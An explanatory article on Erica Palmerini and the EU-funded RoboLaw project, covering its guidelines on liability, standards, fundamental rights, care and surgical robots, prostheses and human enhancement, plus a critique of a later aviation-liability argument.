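# Erica Palmerini and the RoboLaw project: law, robotics and emerging technology

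## Erica Palmerini and the RoboLaw project

Erica Palmerini is an Italian scholar of private law, which covers matters such as contracts, family relations and compensation for harm. She works at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and from 2012 to 2014 she coordinated RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the law and ethics of robotics. The RoboLaw researchers asked whether existing law in Europe could cope with driverless cars, surgical robots, robotic limbs and machines that care for the elderly. They set out their answers in September 2014 in "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" (the Guidelines), which Palmerini edited.

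Palmerini took her law degree at the University of Pisa, where she also teaches, and her doctorate at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna. She is now associate professor in Sant'Anna's Dirpolis Institute, which covers law, politics and development. Sant'Anna lists her main interests as law and technology, medical law, bioethics and tort law (the law of compensation for harm outside a contract). She came to robots fairly late. By the time RoboLaw started, she had spent more than a decade studying how private law protects people when new medical techniques become available. Her early publications listed by Sant'Anna include two comments, from 1998 and 1999, on Italian court rulings about donor conception, one on the husband's consent and the other on the disavowal of paternity. In 2004 she published a study of genetic information and the protection of the person, and from 2007 to 2009 she ran a project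 for the Italian research ministry on genetic identity, disability and discrimination.

After RoboLaw, Palmerini worked on a smaller project on drones in Tuscany (2015–2016) and then turned to artificial intelligence. Her 2023 papers include one on liability for AI systems and one on self-driving cars. Her Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna staff page, *Erica Palmerini*, lists 2025 titles on high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the relation between data protection law and AI regulation, and new kinds of damage from algorithms.

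### Why the project began

The RoboLaw team traced the project to a request from robotics researchers and manufacturers. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, these groups said they could not properly judge the risks and duties in their work until somebody had analysed how law and robotics affect each other. They objected more to uncertainty about the law than to its strictness. A firm that cannot tell whether it will have to pay for an accident will struggle to price or insure its product.

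That is the team's own account, but the funder also wanted such research. The Seventh Framework Programme, then the EU's main research budget, had a 2011 call with a line for "Regulating emerging scientific and technological developments". LMU Munich's *Project Description* shows that RoboLaw won its grant under that line. The original plan had a narrower focus than the finished work. In the objective recorded by CORDIS, the applicants wrote of bionics, neural interfaces and nanotechnology, "with a special focus on human enhancement", meaning the use of technology to push people beyond ordinary human abilities. By the end, the project had added driverless cars and care robots, and it treated enhancement as a longer-term question within the study of prostheses.

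Throughout the project, researchers examined whether existing legal frameworks are adequate and workable given how fast robots are spreading, and how developments in robotics affect the norms, values and social processes that people hold dear.

Legal scholars had written about intelligent machines since the 1980s. Much of that work dealt with software agents, and the RoboLaw team found it sketchy because it proposed no concrete rules and applied to no actual legal system. CORDIS's *The laws and ethics of robotics* is generous in calling RoboLaw the first investigation of these issues. The European robotics project euRobotics had produced a suggestion for a policy paper on legal issues in 2012, and some of RoboLaw's members had worked on an earlier EU network about robot ethics. RoboLaw has a better claim to being the first project devoted entirely to law and robotics in an EU research programme.

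### Partners, money and meetings

RoboLaw started on 1 March 2012 under grant 289092, with an EU contribution of €1,497,966 and a planned length of 24 months. Up2Europe's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe* gives the end date as 31 May 2014, about three months later than planned. The Economist put the total cost at €1.9 million, in an extract reposted in *Robot jurisprudence* (Siegel, 2014).

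Five universities took part. Sant'Anna led the project, with lawyers from Dirpolis and engineers from its BioRobotics Institute, where the project manager, Pericle Salvini, was based. Tilburg University in the Netherlands contributed its institute for law, technology and society, which had about thirty people, half of them lawyers and the rest from fields such as philosophy, psychology and computer science. Tilburg's main job was to chart the existing law. The University of Reading contributed systems engineers who had already run practical experiments with implants meant to extend human abilities, according to *Other members of consortium*, from Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. Philosophers at LMU and at Humboldt University in Berlin handled the ethics.

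Humboldt did most of its work early in the project. Its team, led by the philosopher Volker Gerhardt, completed a report on human enhancement and in March 2013 invited papers for a special journal issue on the subject. It then handed the lead on that issue to Munich, which finished the editing and ran the peer review.

The team also consulted people outside the universities. It held public meetings in Reading (25 June 2013), Munich (29 October 2013) and Pisa (15 January 2014) on which technologies and problems most needed attention, and sent online questionnaires to groups including robot makers, insurers, trade unions, carers and standards bodies. Participants included car companies, surgeons who operate with robots and what the organisers called "cyborg associations". This consultation was part of the project's design. RoboLaw's members tried to apply responsible research and innovation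 to their own work. This approach, already adopted in EU research policy, involves affected people and considers ethical values while a technology is still being developed.

### Mapping the existing law

Before recommending anything, the researchers surveyed the rules that already applied. They defined robots broadly to include industrial machines, autonomous vehicles, care robots, software agents and people with robotic body parts. They found no law specific to robots in the countries they examined. (South Korea, which the survey did not cover, had passed a statute in 2008 to promote its intelligent robot industry.) So they sorted the general law into five themes.

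The first issue was health and safety. Industrial robots work in controlled spaces among trained staff, and engineers had already written a standard for them, ISO 10218. Service robots work in homes, hospitals and streets around untrained people, and the researchers expected many new rules for those settings. Technical standards are soft law, as are codes of conduct and recommendations, because they guide behaviour without being legally binding. Hard law, such as a statute or an EU directive, is binding. However, a judge deciding whether a manufacturer took proper care may well consider whether it followed the standard, so the distinction is not absolute.

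The second theme is liability. Under fault liability, an injured person must show that somebody failed to take proper care. In RoboLaw's terms, this means that a maker, owner or user could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. Strict liability removes that requirement, so the responsible person pays even if they were careful. Product liability is strict liability for producers. Under the EU directive of 1985, the victim had to prove damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The producer could still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

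Suppose a robotic hand fails while its wearer is driving. In a fault claim the wearer would have to show what the engineers did wrong, while a product liability claim would require only proof that the hand was defective and that the defect caused the crash. Even that can be hard to prove because, as the researchers pointed out, a robot's behaviour may depend on hardware, self-learning software, sensors and unpredictable surroundings all at once, and a victim may not have the evidence to trace an accident to one of them. A no-fault scheme avoids the problem by paying victims from a fund or an insurance policy without proof of fault or defect.

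The researchers found fewer problems with the other three themes. Patent, trademark and copyright law seemed to fit robots reasonably well, though it was unclear whether a work produced by a robot could have copyright. The United Kingdom had legislation in favour of protecting such works, while other countries had none and seemed to deny protection. Data protection law already applied to robots that record people, and designers could build some of its requirements, such as encryption, into the machine. The researchers were less sure about small devices embedded everywhere in daily life, where it may be unclear on whose behalf a robot collects data. The fifth theme was whether a robot could make a contract. In every jurisdiction they studied, a robot could act only as a person's tool, because no legal system gave robots legal personality, the status of holding rights and duties in one's own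 name.

Alongside this survey, the team linked fundamental rights to the human abilities that robots may restore, extend or endanger. Its main reference was the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Charter protects human dignity, privacy and personal data, and has separate articles on the rights of the elderly, the integration of people with disabilities, access to healthcare and consumer protection. A single care robot can affect nearly all of these rights, since it may help an old person to keep living at home but also film them there.

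### Four machines

The team concluded that robotics was too varied for a single answer to whether existing law was enough, and chose four applications to study in depth. Andrea Bertolini, a private law specialist at Sant'Anna, explained the choice in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article on the robotics news site Robohub. The team considered novelty, social impact and relevance, as well as its own engineers' expertise. It left out drones and military robots because they fell outside that expertise.

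In each study, engineers first described how the device works, and an ethical analysis followed. Lawyers then examined what the current rules would encourage people to do and proposed changes where the effect looked bad.

The Guidelines are a collective work, which Palmerini edited. Bertolini and Palmerini name the chapter authors in the notes to "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe" (the 2014 Parliament paper), which they wrote for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The Parliament published it in *Upcoming issues of EU law*, with papers by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014). Its notes cite the chapters as follows.

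| Application | Partner that did the study | Chapter authors cited |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | Tilburg | Schellekens |
| Surgical robots | Sant'Anna and Munich | Azzarri, Bertolini |
| Prostheses | Sant'Anna | Salvini, Controzzi, Cempini, Carpaneto, Bertolini |
| Care robots | Sant'Anna | Nocco |

The Tilburg researchers found it a distinct possibility that liability law, especially product liability, would discourage manufacturers from bringing automated vehicles to market. They thought insurance could soften this effect without removing the incentive to build safe cars, and recommended seriously considering Sweden's system, in which victims claim from their own side's insurer. The Sant'Anna team had a similar concern about prostheses. Because an artificial limb goes everywhere with its wearer, its producer can hardly predict what a failure might cost, so the team argued for other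 ways of securing safety and compensation.

People disagree even about whether care robots are desirable. Supporters expect more independence for elderly and disabled people and some relief for their families, while critics fear isolation and dependence on a device. Bertolini cites Nocco's chapter for practical proposals, including tax relief to encourage people to take out long-term care insurance while young. The policy could later pay for a robot.

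The surgical study produced the most concrete recommendation of the four. In interviews, doctors told the researchers that anyone with access to a surgical robot could decide to operate with it, whatever their training. The EU directive on medical devices covered the machine's safety and performance but not the operator's skill. Azzarri and Bertolini therefore proposed a European certificate for surgeons who operate with robots. As Bertolini describes it in the 2014 Parliament paper, medical faculties or university hospitals would teach a course of theory, simulator practice and participation in real operations. Surgeons would then take a final exam and renew the certificate through continuing education.

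Bertolini argued that training should reduce accidents and that a common certificate would let surgeons move between member states, whereas separate national requirements could shut some of them out. To support the first point, he cited the many American lawsuits alleging that Intuitive Surgical, maker of the da Vinci robot, had failed to train surgeons properly. Because these are allegations, they are weak evidence of how much harm poor training had done. Still, there was a gap in the rules, and the proposal does not depend on any particular view of what robots are.

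It has been only partly achieved. The European Union of Medical Specialists (UEMS) now offers an examination and diploma in robotic surgery, but according to UEMS's *Robotic Assisted EBSQ Examinations* the title carries no automatic right to independent practice. It is an additional qualification, whereas Azzarri and Bertolini wanted one that surgeons would need in order to operate. In England, now outside the EU, the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) reports that surgeons still described access to training and assessment as a problem.

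### The Guidelines reach Brussels

The consortium released the Guidelines on 22 September 2014, and Palmerini and Bertolini presented them at the European Parliament two days later. Live Science's *Robot Laws* likened the document to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, as a set of principles for how robots should behave. Bertolini rejected that reading in his Robohub article. The recommendations are for legislators, and the team had given up on a single code for robots.

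By its own count, the project also produced 16 journal articles, 11 book chapters, four special issues, four books, 26 conference presentations and a doctoral dissertation. Palmerini received the 2013 World Technology Award in the law category for RoboLaw, and Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna noted that she was the only Italian to win one that year. She received the prize almost a year before the Guidelines appeared, so it cannot be a judgement on them.

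The 2014 Parliament paper is a better guide to Palmerini's own views than the Guidelines, because its two authors stated who wrote each part. She wrote the chapters on Europe's role in regulation, on fundamental rights and responsible innovation, and on human enhancement, along with a section on healthcare robots. Bertolini wrote the rest, including everything on liability.

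## Palmerini's view of how law should deal with new technology

Palmerini set out her position in a few texts that she wrote alone. The earliest grew out of a workshop in Pisa on 21 and 22 June 2012, which she introduced as RoboLaw's coordinator. According to the programme, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Regulating Technological Development at the Intersection of Science and Law* (2012), the first day was for theory. On the second, speakers described how law had dealt with food technology, telecommunications and energy, and Gurvinder Virk of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) spoke about robot standards.

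The papers became *Law and technology* (2013), a 360-page volume that Palmerini edited with Elettra Stradella and the first in RoboLaw's book series. Palmerini wrote the opening chapter, *The interplay between law and technology, or the RoboLaw project in context* (pp. 7–24), which introduces the project within the wider study of law and technology. She made her fullest case for a European policy in her chapters of the 2014 Parliament paper, which is part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues.

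### Soft law and binding law

Palmerini gives two reasons why national parliaments find technology hard to regulate. Researchers and manufacturers work across borders, so one country's statute covers only part of what they do. Products also change faster than legislators can amend the law. For the second problem, she borrows the idea of "regulatory connection" from the legal scholars Roger Brownsword and Morag Goodwin, which is that legislators must first connect their rules to a new technology and then keep them connected as it changes.

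Soft law works better on both counts. ISO and the European standards organisations write rules for many countries at once, and can revise them without waiting for a parliament. Firms and professionals can also draw up codes of conduct for their own field, which people in that field are more likely to accept. Palmerini calls such instruments "homeostatic", a word she takes from the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who spoke at the 2012 workshop. They adjust to changing surroundings, much as a body keeps its temperature steady.

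She then argues that soft law is insufficient. Rules for many countries have to fit different legal systems, so their drafters can either keep to general statements that nobody disputes or go into technical detail, mostly about safety. Either way, they do not address the ethical questions. For instance, a standard might limit how hard a care robot's arm can press against a person without settling whether the robot may film her. Compliance is also voluntary, so soft law cannot give firms the legal certainty they had asked for.

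Palmerini also objects that letting standards bodies write the rules gives private organisations too much power, since they do part of a legislator's work and their standards can influence who pays after an accident. She wants these bodies to respect the rule of law and let more people take part, but even then she thinks it open to dispute whether they would put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. She is content for ISO to write safety standards for robots, but questions whether technical bodies should set the rules for highly sensitive or risky activities.

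Palmerini proposes a layered European framework that begins with general principles. The EU could add a code of conduct modelled on the "Nanocode", which the European Commission recommended in 2008 for nanoscience and nanotechnology research. The code would be voluntary, but a robot built in line with it would count as safe, ethically acceptable and fit for sale throughout the European market. Palmerini also wants the EU to consider binding rules on selected matters, such as liability, privacy, safety standards and staff qualifications. These rules could cover a single application or a problem that several applications share, and existing law would continue to apply alongside them.

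The code would be soft law, so her objections apply to it too. She expects the commercial advantage to persuade firms to comply, but a voluntary code cannot give them access to a market by itself. A binding act would have to attach that benefit to it. EU product law already does this for safety. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised technical standard gets a legal presumption that its product meets the corresponding requirements. Extending the presumption to ethics would be a much bigger step, because a laboratory can test whether a robot stops when it touches someone but has no comparable test for respect for human dignity.

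Bertolini is more positive about standards in his chapter of the same paper. He thinks they may be the most effective way to make devices safe, because experts can update them more easily than legislators can pass a law, and he suggests that certification could even justify limits on a producer's liability. He and Palmerini agree that experts should write detailed safety rules, but she puts more weight on the issues those rules leave out, where fundamental rights become relevant.

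### Two uses of fundamental rights

Palmerini wants legislators to use rights, first of all, as limits. Engineers should design robots in ways that protect dignity, identity, health and privacy, with safeguards built into the machine where possible. If neither careful design nor information for users can prevent a robot from harming those values, the responsible course is not to make or deploy it, and she accepts that a legal ban or moratorium could support that choice. Existing rights may also need to expand to cover new threats. As an example, she cites work by Mark Gasson and Bert-Jaap Koops on attacks against human implants, in which a criminal tampers with a device inside somebody's body.

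Rights can also help legislators identify the robots that deserve support. Palmerini calls rights a "test-bed" for whether an application is desirable. She argues that if a robot helps people enjoy a right, the law should treat it favourably so that firms have a reason to develop it. She connects this to responsible research and innovation, under which, in her account, a technology must be ethically acceptable and should meet a need in society. She gives particular weight to products that improve life for deprived and vulnerable people.

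This second use extends her position beyond prohibitions. Palmerini would have the legislator ask whether a robotic arm endangers its wearer, and also whether disabled people are missing out on a useful arm because the current rules make it unprofitable. The RoboLaw studies apply this reasoning when they propose special liability rules for surgical robots, prostheses and care robots.

Palmerini's willingness to consider a ban is in tension with Bertolini's opening chapter. He warns that if European rules are too strict, firms elsewhere will develop the product anyway and later sell it in Europe, built to another country's standards. He accepts that banning its use might prevent this, if the authorities could enforce the ban and public demand did not weaken it. Palmerini does not address this problem, but it would seldom arise under her narrow conditions for a ban.

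### Healthcare robots

Palmerini chose healthcare to show both uses of rights. Europe has an ageing population, a growing demand for care and too few people to provide it. Care robots can fetch objects, remind people to take their medicine and put them in touch with relatives or a doctor. Surgical robots can reach places in the body without open surgery and shorten recovery. Prostheses and exoskeletons (powered frames worn on the body) restore lost movement. All these technologies serve rights in the EU Charter.

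The same machines can also damage the rights they support. Palmerini worries about the loss of privacy at home and about how care by a machine affects a person's emotions and identity. A bionic limb connected to the nervous system may give its wearer more independence, but it also raises questions about bodily integrity and makes the wearer vulnerable in new ways.

Palmerini concludes that healthcare robots need stricter rules and more support. Patients are more vulnerable than ordinary consumers, and a partly autonomous robot may do something unexpected that an impaired user cannot stop, so she wants stricter standards for these robots than for general-purpose devices. She thinks clinical trial procedures, which were designed mainly for medicines, are poorly suited to medical robots. The sector also does not attract enough private investment, and she wants regulators to help overcome the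 economic obstacles.

These aims are compatible as long as somebody pays for the extra safety. Tougher standards make a device more expensive to develop, and the cost could outweigh the incentive for a product with few users. Palmerini does not say how much safety, if any, she would give up to get a useful robot to patients sooner.

Palmerini argues that the EU should act because Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it a role in public health, and because differing national rules could obstruct trade in medical robots. She cites the 2001 directive on clinical trials of medicines, which set common rules partly to avoid such obstacles to trade. The treaty supports her argument better on the safety of devices than on the organisation of care, which Article 168 leaves to member states.

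### Human enhancement

A device that restores an ability can often exceed it. Palmerini (2024), in *Il potenziamento umano tra ideologia e mercato* ("Human enhancement between ideology and market"), gives the example of Neil Harbisson, a Catalan artist who sees only in shades of grey. A device implanted in his skull turns colours into sounds, which compensates for his condition. It also picks up infrared and ultraviolet, which humans cannot see.

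Cases like this make it hard to separate therapy from enhancement. Palmerini wrote in chapter 9 of the 2014 Parliament paper that the distinction relies on ideas of health and normal functioning, which vary between cultures and change over time. She still keeps the distinction because health systems and insurers need some way to decide what to pay for.

Palmerini had little patience with the quarrel between transhumanists, who want technology to overcome human limits, and bioconservatives, who oppose this. She found the transhumanist argument from personal freedom too simple. People already alter their bodies, and some scholars treat this as part of a right to build one's own identity, but one person's choice can affect everyone else. If many workers took a drug that improved concentration, their colleagues might feel obliged to take it too. In 2024 she added that someone with X-ray vision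 would intrude on other people's privacy, and that if enough people lengthened their working lives with anti-ageing treatments, governments might raise the retirement age for everyone.

She therefore insists on a freedom to refuse. Some deaf people decline cochlear implants, which provide a sense of sound, because they regard deafness as part of their identity, not a disability. Palmerini uses their choice to show that refusing a device can matter as much to someone as having it. Similarly, she reads human dignity as protecting what makes each person distinctive, which gives a reason to oppose enhancements that would make people more alike.

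Palmerini also disputes the claim that enhancement must be good because it increases overall welfare. Improving one ability may weaken another. For example, researchers have not settled whether drugs that sharpen attention reduce creativity. She adds that vulnerability and dependence have some value, since they encourage people to care for one another, and that technology could never remove them anyway. Somebody who relies on a brain implant has acquired a new dependence. The argument that vulnerability and dependence have value is the weakest of these. It might persuade a person to decline an enhancement, but it is a poor reason for the law to withhold one from somebody who wants it.

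Her case for European action on enhancement is mostly practical. She concedes that enhancement appears to fall outside the EU's direct powers, but national laws will probably differ, as they do on other bioethical questions, and patients can travel. This raises the questions of whether a clinic could advertise an enhancement in a country that prohibits it, and whether that country could turn away an EU citizen who had undergone the procedure elsewhere. She recommends public debate, publicly funded research and clear EU guidelines. Guidelines are again soft law, but the EU may have little else available in this field.

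### Implants and the gap in medical device law

In 2015 Palmerini examined body implants that process and transmit information. She asked whether EU law protected the people who carried them and whether gaps in that law were holding back valuable technology. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists the 2017 version of this work as *A legal perspective on body implants for therapy and enhancement*.

The most obvious gap was that EU directives regulated medical devices closely but did not cover devices with no medical purpose, however invasive they were. Palmerini cites *Brain Products v BioSemi*, a 2012 case in which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that equipment for recording brain activity counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use.

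She also looked at clinical investigations, the studies in which researchers try a device on people, and concentrated on advanced prostheses and brain-computer interfaces. Her third concern was security, because an implant connected to a network can expose its wearer to an attack on the device or to misuse of the data. Palmerini found the rules inadequate, as did Harmon, Haddow and Gilman (2015), who used evidence from experts in *New risks inadequately managed* to assess how European device law handled "smart" implants.

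Palmerini also argued that a therapeutic device, once implanted, can deserve the same legal treatment as a body part, and noted that this reasoning had already succeeded in court. The classification matters because the law treats injury to a person more seriously than damage to property. She did not think the argument applied equally to devices unconnected with health or bodily integrity. This distinction is hard to reconcile with her doubts about the line between therapy and enhancement, because a court would have to decide on which side an implant like Harbisson's falls.

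The EU has since narrowed the first gap. Its Medical Devices Regulation was adopted in 2017 and has applied since 26 May 2021. As Palmerini explains, it also covers certain risky products that have no medical purpose, listed in Annex XVI. The list includes equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields. It also includes products that surgeons place in the body, but only if they serve to modify the anatomy or fix body parts in place. The regulation may still not cover an implant that gives its wearer a new sense, or a headset that only records brain activity.

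The regulation also has detailed rules on clinical investigations. According to BSI, the British standards body, the rules cover any systematic study of a device's safety or performance in "one or more human subjects", so a trial of a bionic hand on one patient counts. Studies that began before May 2021 could finish under the old directives. Palmerini reports that EU legislators addressed cybersecurity first in medical device law and then in the general product safety rules of 2023.

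She has since turned to products that people buy for themselves. A firm that sells a gadget for "wellness" can often avoid medical device law, and then needs neither laboratory tests of safety and effectiveness nor prior approval. The risks may be modest, but studies of non-invasive brain stimulation have reported burns, insomnia and, with the wrong settings, seizures. In one survey of home users, some parents said they had used brain stimulation on children with attention disorders or poor marks.

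Palmerini looks to consumer law for this market, since it prohibits misleading claims and applies a stricter test to advertising aimed at children. She cites an American precedent: the maker of the brain-training app Lumosity agreed to pay $2 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceptive advertising. This approach is more modest than her 2014 proposal, but authorities can carry it out with their existing powers.

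### Who decides

Palmerini's approach requires someone to judge which technologies society should want, and rights are not always enough to decide this. A robot that watches over a person with dementia may protect her health but reduce her privacy. The Charter includes rights to both, but a legislator cannot tell from that which should take priority.

In the 2014 Parliament paper, she argued that the public should decide. Writing about enhancement, she called experts alone "partial actors" and said that only democratic debate could produce policies for its ethical use. For robotics in general, she relied on responsible research and innovation, an approach that specifies whom a government should involve but not how to resolve disagreements among them.

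By 2024 Palmerini was franker about the limits of principles. She observed that equality can support enhancement, since better abilities might make up for genetic bad luck, or count against it, since they might go only to those who can pay. People can also invoke dignity for opposite conclusions. She found none of the main arguments decisive, either for tolerating enhancement unconditionally or for rejecting it outright.

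Palmerini would divide decisions about human enhancement among the public, judges and hospital ethics committees. The public would still debate any general policy, and judges would rule on particular enhancements when disputes arose, drawing on fundamental rights and medical law. Before a dispute reached court, ethics committees could consider patients' requests and proposals for drug trials, weighing general principles and the best interests of the person involved. The idea has some basis in Italy, where the doctors' code of conduct already includes an article on enhancement, although several legal scholars have criticised it as confused. Palmerini expects this approach to widen the aims of medicine gradually, without heavy-handed prohibitions.

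In her 2014 chapters, Palmerini would have the law favour some kinds of robot over others. A committee is less help with this choice than with a single patient's request for an implant. A parliament that gives care robots a tax break or a gentler liability rule has to decide for everyone, usually before it knows how well the robots work. Palmerini lists the rights it should consider and gives strong preference to the vulnerable, but she offers no method for weighing one right against another.

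## The 2017 article on four dilemmas in regulating robots

In March 2017 six members of the RoboLaw team published the project's main conclusions in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Their article, *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes et al., 2017), describes four dilemmas that legislators face with robots and suggests ways of handling them. Palmerini wrote it with Ronald Leenes and Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg, Federica Lucivero of King's College London, and her Sant'Anna colleagues Bertolini and Salvini.

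The authors do not say who wrote what, but some passages can be traced to earlier work. The passages on rights, soft law and healthcare closely follow chapters that Palmerini signed in the 2014 Parliament paper, in the collection by Heusel and colleagues. The passage on liability follows Bertolini's chapters in the same paper.

### What counts as a robot

The authors place robots along five dimensions: their nature (physical or virtual), their autonomy, their task, the environment they work in and their interaction with people. These dimensions help to classify robots but do not distinguish them from other things. The usual tests of autonomy, a physical body and human likeness also fail, because a surgical robot need not be autonomous, a software agent has no body, and an industrial arm does not look human. The authors instead distinguish robots by their programmability, meaning that somebody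 can write a behaviour into the object as software and the object can carry it out.

This definition is very broad. The article accepts that it makes a traffic light a robot, different from a driverless car only in complexity. The da Vinci surgical robot qualifies because its computer filters out the surgeon's tremor and scales each movement, whereas a knife runs no program. By the same test, a modern washing machine is a robot. According to the introduction, however, robots merit legislators' interest because they seem to act with some autonomy. Programmability is therefore little help in identifying which machines need attention, and the rest of the article hardly relies on it.

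Leenes and colleagues define regulation as an intentional attempt to influence the behaviour of people, or of other entities with the legal capacity to act. Robots have no such capacity, so the rules have to address those who design, build or work with them. Leenes and colleagues therefore prefer the term "robotics regulation" to "regulating robots". They use the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's four ways of influencing behaviour: law, the market, social norms and "code" (the design of the technology itself). They attach one dilemma to each, mainly to organise the material.

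### Law: durable rules or clear ones

The article describes the complaint that law always lags behind technology as often a knee-jerk reaction, and points out that liability law has coped with many earlier inventions.

When a rule needs changing, its drafters must decide how general to make it. A technology-neutral rule is defined by the interest it protects, so it lasts longer. For example, "secrecy of the post" covers letters, while "secrecy of communication" also covers email. The broader rule gives people less certainty, because they have to work out what counts as communication. Timing is also difficult, since firms want clear rules early but a statute passed too soon can obstruct research.

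Prostheses show that neutral wording is sometimes not enough. An artificial limb begins as a thing, but the authors, like Palmerini in 2015, suggest that the law could treat it as part of the body once the wearer cannot take it off. Constitutional protection would then apply. An office could not make the wearer switch the limb off, except perhaps for safety, and police would need the same grounds to search it as to search a body. The protection would also cover a recorder inside the limb that stores nerve signals and motor commands. The authors do not discuss how this would affect accident claims. After a crash, the recorder might hold the best evidence of what went wrong, but another person injured in the crash would need access to something the law treats as part of the wearer's body.

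The line between therapy and enhancement poses a similar problem. Drawing on a study by Koops, the authors explain how metaphors shape the debate. People who picture therapy and enhancement as two territories look for the right border, those who picture a slippery slope want to avoid enhancement, and those who see a lifestyle choice find little need for public rules. As an alternative, the authors turn to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which concerns what people are actually able to do and be. A legislator could then consider whether a device widens its wearer's choices, without first defining normal health. The authors conclude that legislators must decide what they want medical law and bodily integrity to achieve, but do not make that decision themselves.

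### The market: one faulty hand

The article's section on the market considers how to encourage innovation while protecting people from harm. Liability law is meant to make producers careful and to compensate victims. The article repeats the concern from RoboLaw's studies of cars and prostheses that liability law may deter producers from innovating, which it calls a "technology-chilling effect".

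The article's example is a robotic hand, which can hold a glass, carry a weight or drive a vehicle. If a fault makes the fingers open for a second, the wearer may break a glass at dinner or crash on a motorway and injure several people. The same fault could cause a few euros of damage or several million.

To price this risk, an insurer needs to know how often the hand will fail and what a failure will cost on average. Laboratory tests can help with the first figure, but the second depends on what the wearer is doing at the time. If a firm has sold 1,000 hands, one €2 million crash adds €2,000 to the cost of each. Bertolini adds in his 2014 chapters that prostheses have few potential users, so insurance would be hard to obtain. The small market is the stronger part of the argument, because a bolt maker cannot foresee every use of its product either but sells enough bolts to spread the cost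 of a rare disaster.

The authors therefore propose separating safety from compensation. Detailed technical standards would set how safe a device must be before producers can sell it, and separate rules would spread the cost of the remaining accidents. Bertolini compared several such compensation rules in 2014. They would work as follows if the hand caused a crash.

| Arrangement | Who pays the injured person | Who bears the cost in the end |
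|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The producer, if the victim proves a defect | The producer, and buyers through the price |
| Capped liability | The producer, up to a maximum | The producer up to the cap, the victim above it |
| Compulsory insurance for the owner | The owner's insurer | Owners through premiums, or the producer if the insurer can reclaim the money |
| Exemption for the producer alone | Nobody, unless someone else is liable | The victim |
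| No-fault scheme | A fund or the victim's own insurer | Whoever finances it: users, producers or the state |

For driverless cars, Bertolini thought Europe could build on existing motor insurance. He noted that the chilling effect would remain if insurers could reclaim their payments from the producer, so he suggested exempting producers whose cars met the standards. For prostheses, he preferred a no-fault fund that the state would run or at least subsidise. Producers would contribute through a tax or a share of the sale price. Victims would only have to show that the accident involved the prosthesis. They would receive money sooner and with more certainty, but usually less. For surgical robots, he suggested that patients sue the surgeon or hospital, and that the hospital then pursue the producer if the machine had failed.

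Both texts justify special treatment by a robot's social value, whatever its degree of autonomy. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017) contrasts this functional approach with an "ontological" one, which starts from the nature of the machine. Bertolini argued for favouring prostheses in particular because the UN disability convention commits its parties to promoting assistive technology.

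### Does liability deter innovation?

The article relies heavily on an American example. A footnote says that litigation almost erased the US "commercial aviation industry", and that after Congress limited liability in 1994, producers did not appear to invest less in safety, since accidents fell. This is the wrong industry, because the 1994 law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act, excludes airlines. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) explains that it covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats outside scheduled passenger service. It also protects the manufacturer only once the aircraft or the relevant part is 18 years old. Even then, people injured on the ground can sue, as can patients on medical flights and victims of a manufacturer that hid safety information from the regulator.

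The industry had collapsed. According to Rodriguez, annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Beech, a leading manufacturer, examined 203 crashes that federal agencies had investigated. The agencies had blamed none of them on a design or manufacturing defect, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Cessna closed its single-engine production lines in 1986, and its chief executive blamed the closure entirely on litigation. The company started building a new factory after the act passed.

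Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, also found a strong effect, attributing a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to rising liability costs and estimating that an ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. If they are right, liability made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. But the industry had other problems, including recessions, a falling number of pilots and overproduction in the late 1970s. Sales had recovered to only about 3,000 a year by 2001, so liability was probably one cause among several.

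The claim about producers' safety investment has less support. The article cites Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), which studied what happened when aircraft passed the 18-year limit. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reported that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%. Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper reported that people flew the exempt planes less often, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The economists chose this comparison because it held manufacturers' design decisions constant, since those had been made 18 years earlier. It therefore cannot show whether producers stay careful without liability.

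Their theoretical model predicts that producers become less careful. Let *L* be the loss from an accident and *s* the share of it that the producer must pay, from 0 to 1. The producer keeps spending on safety until

*s* × *L* × (the reduction in accident probability from a little more spending) = the cost of that spending.

The producer takes the whole loss into account when *s* is 1, but liability gives it no reason to spend anything when *s* is 0, as under a full exemption. Pilots can offset some of the danger by flying more cautiously, but the wearer of a robotic hand can do little about faulty software. An exemption for prostheses would also start on the day of sale, before 18 years of use had revealed the defects.

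Leenes and colleagues expect standards and concern for reputation to keep producers careful. But standards are slow to address unknown hazards, and in 2014 Bertolini reported that neither ISO nor the European standards bodies had one for robotic prostheses. Reputation also works poorly when there are few producers. Critics of the aviation act pointed to the Beech V-tail Bonanza, whose tail failures usually killed those on board. Beech denied the defect for more than 25 years and admitted it only after two prominent court cases and a failed attempt to suppress a federal report. Rodriguez replies that the act's exception for concealment would probably have let victims sue. Even so, the episode is a good argument for keeping lawsuits available when official oversight fails.

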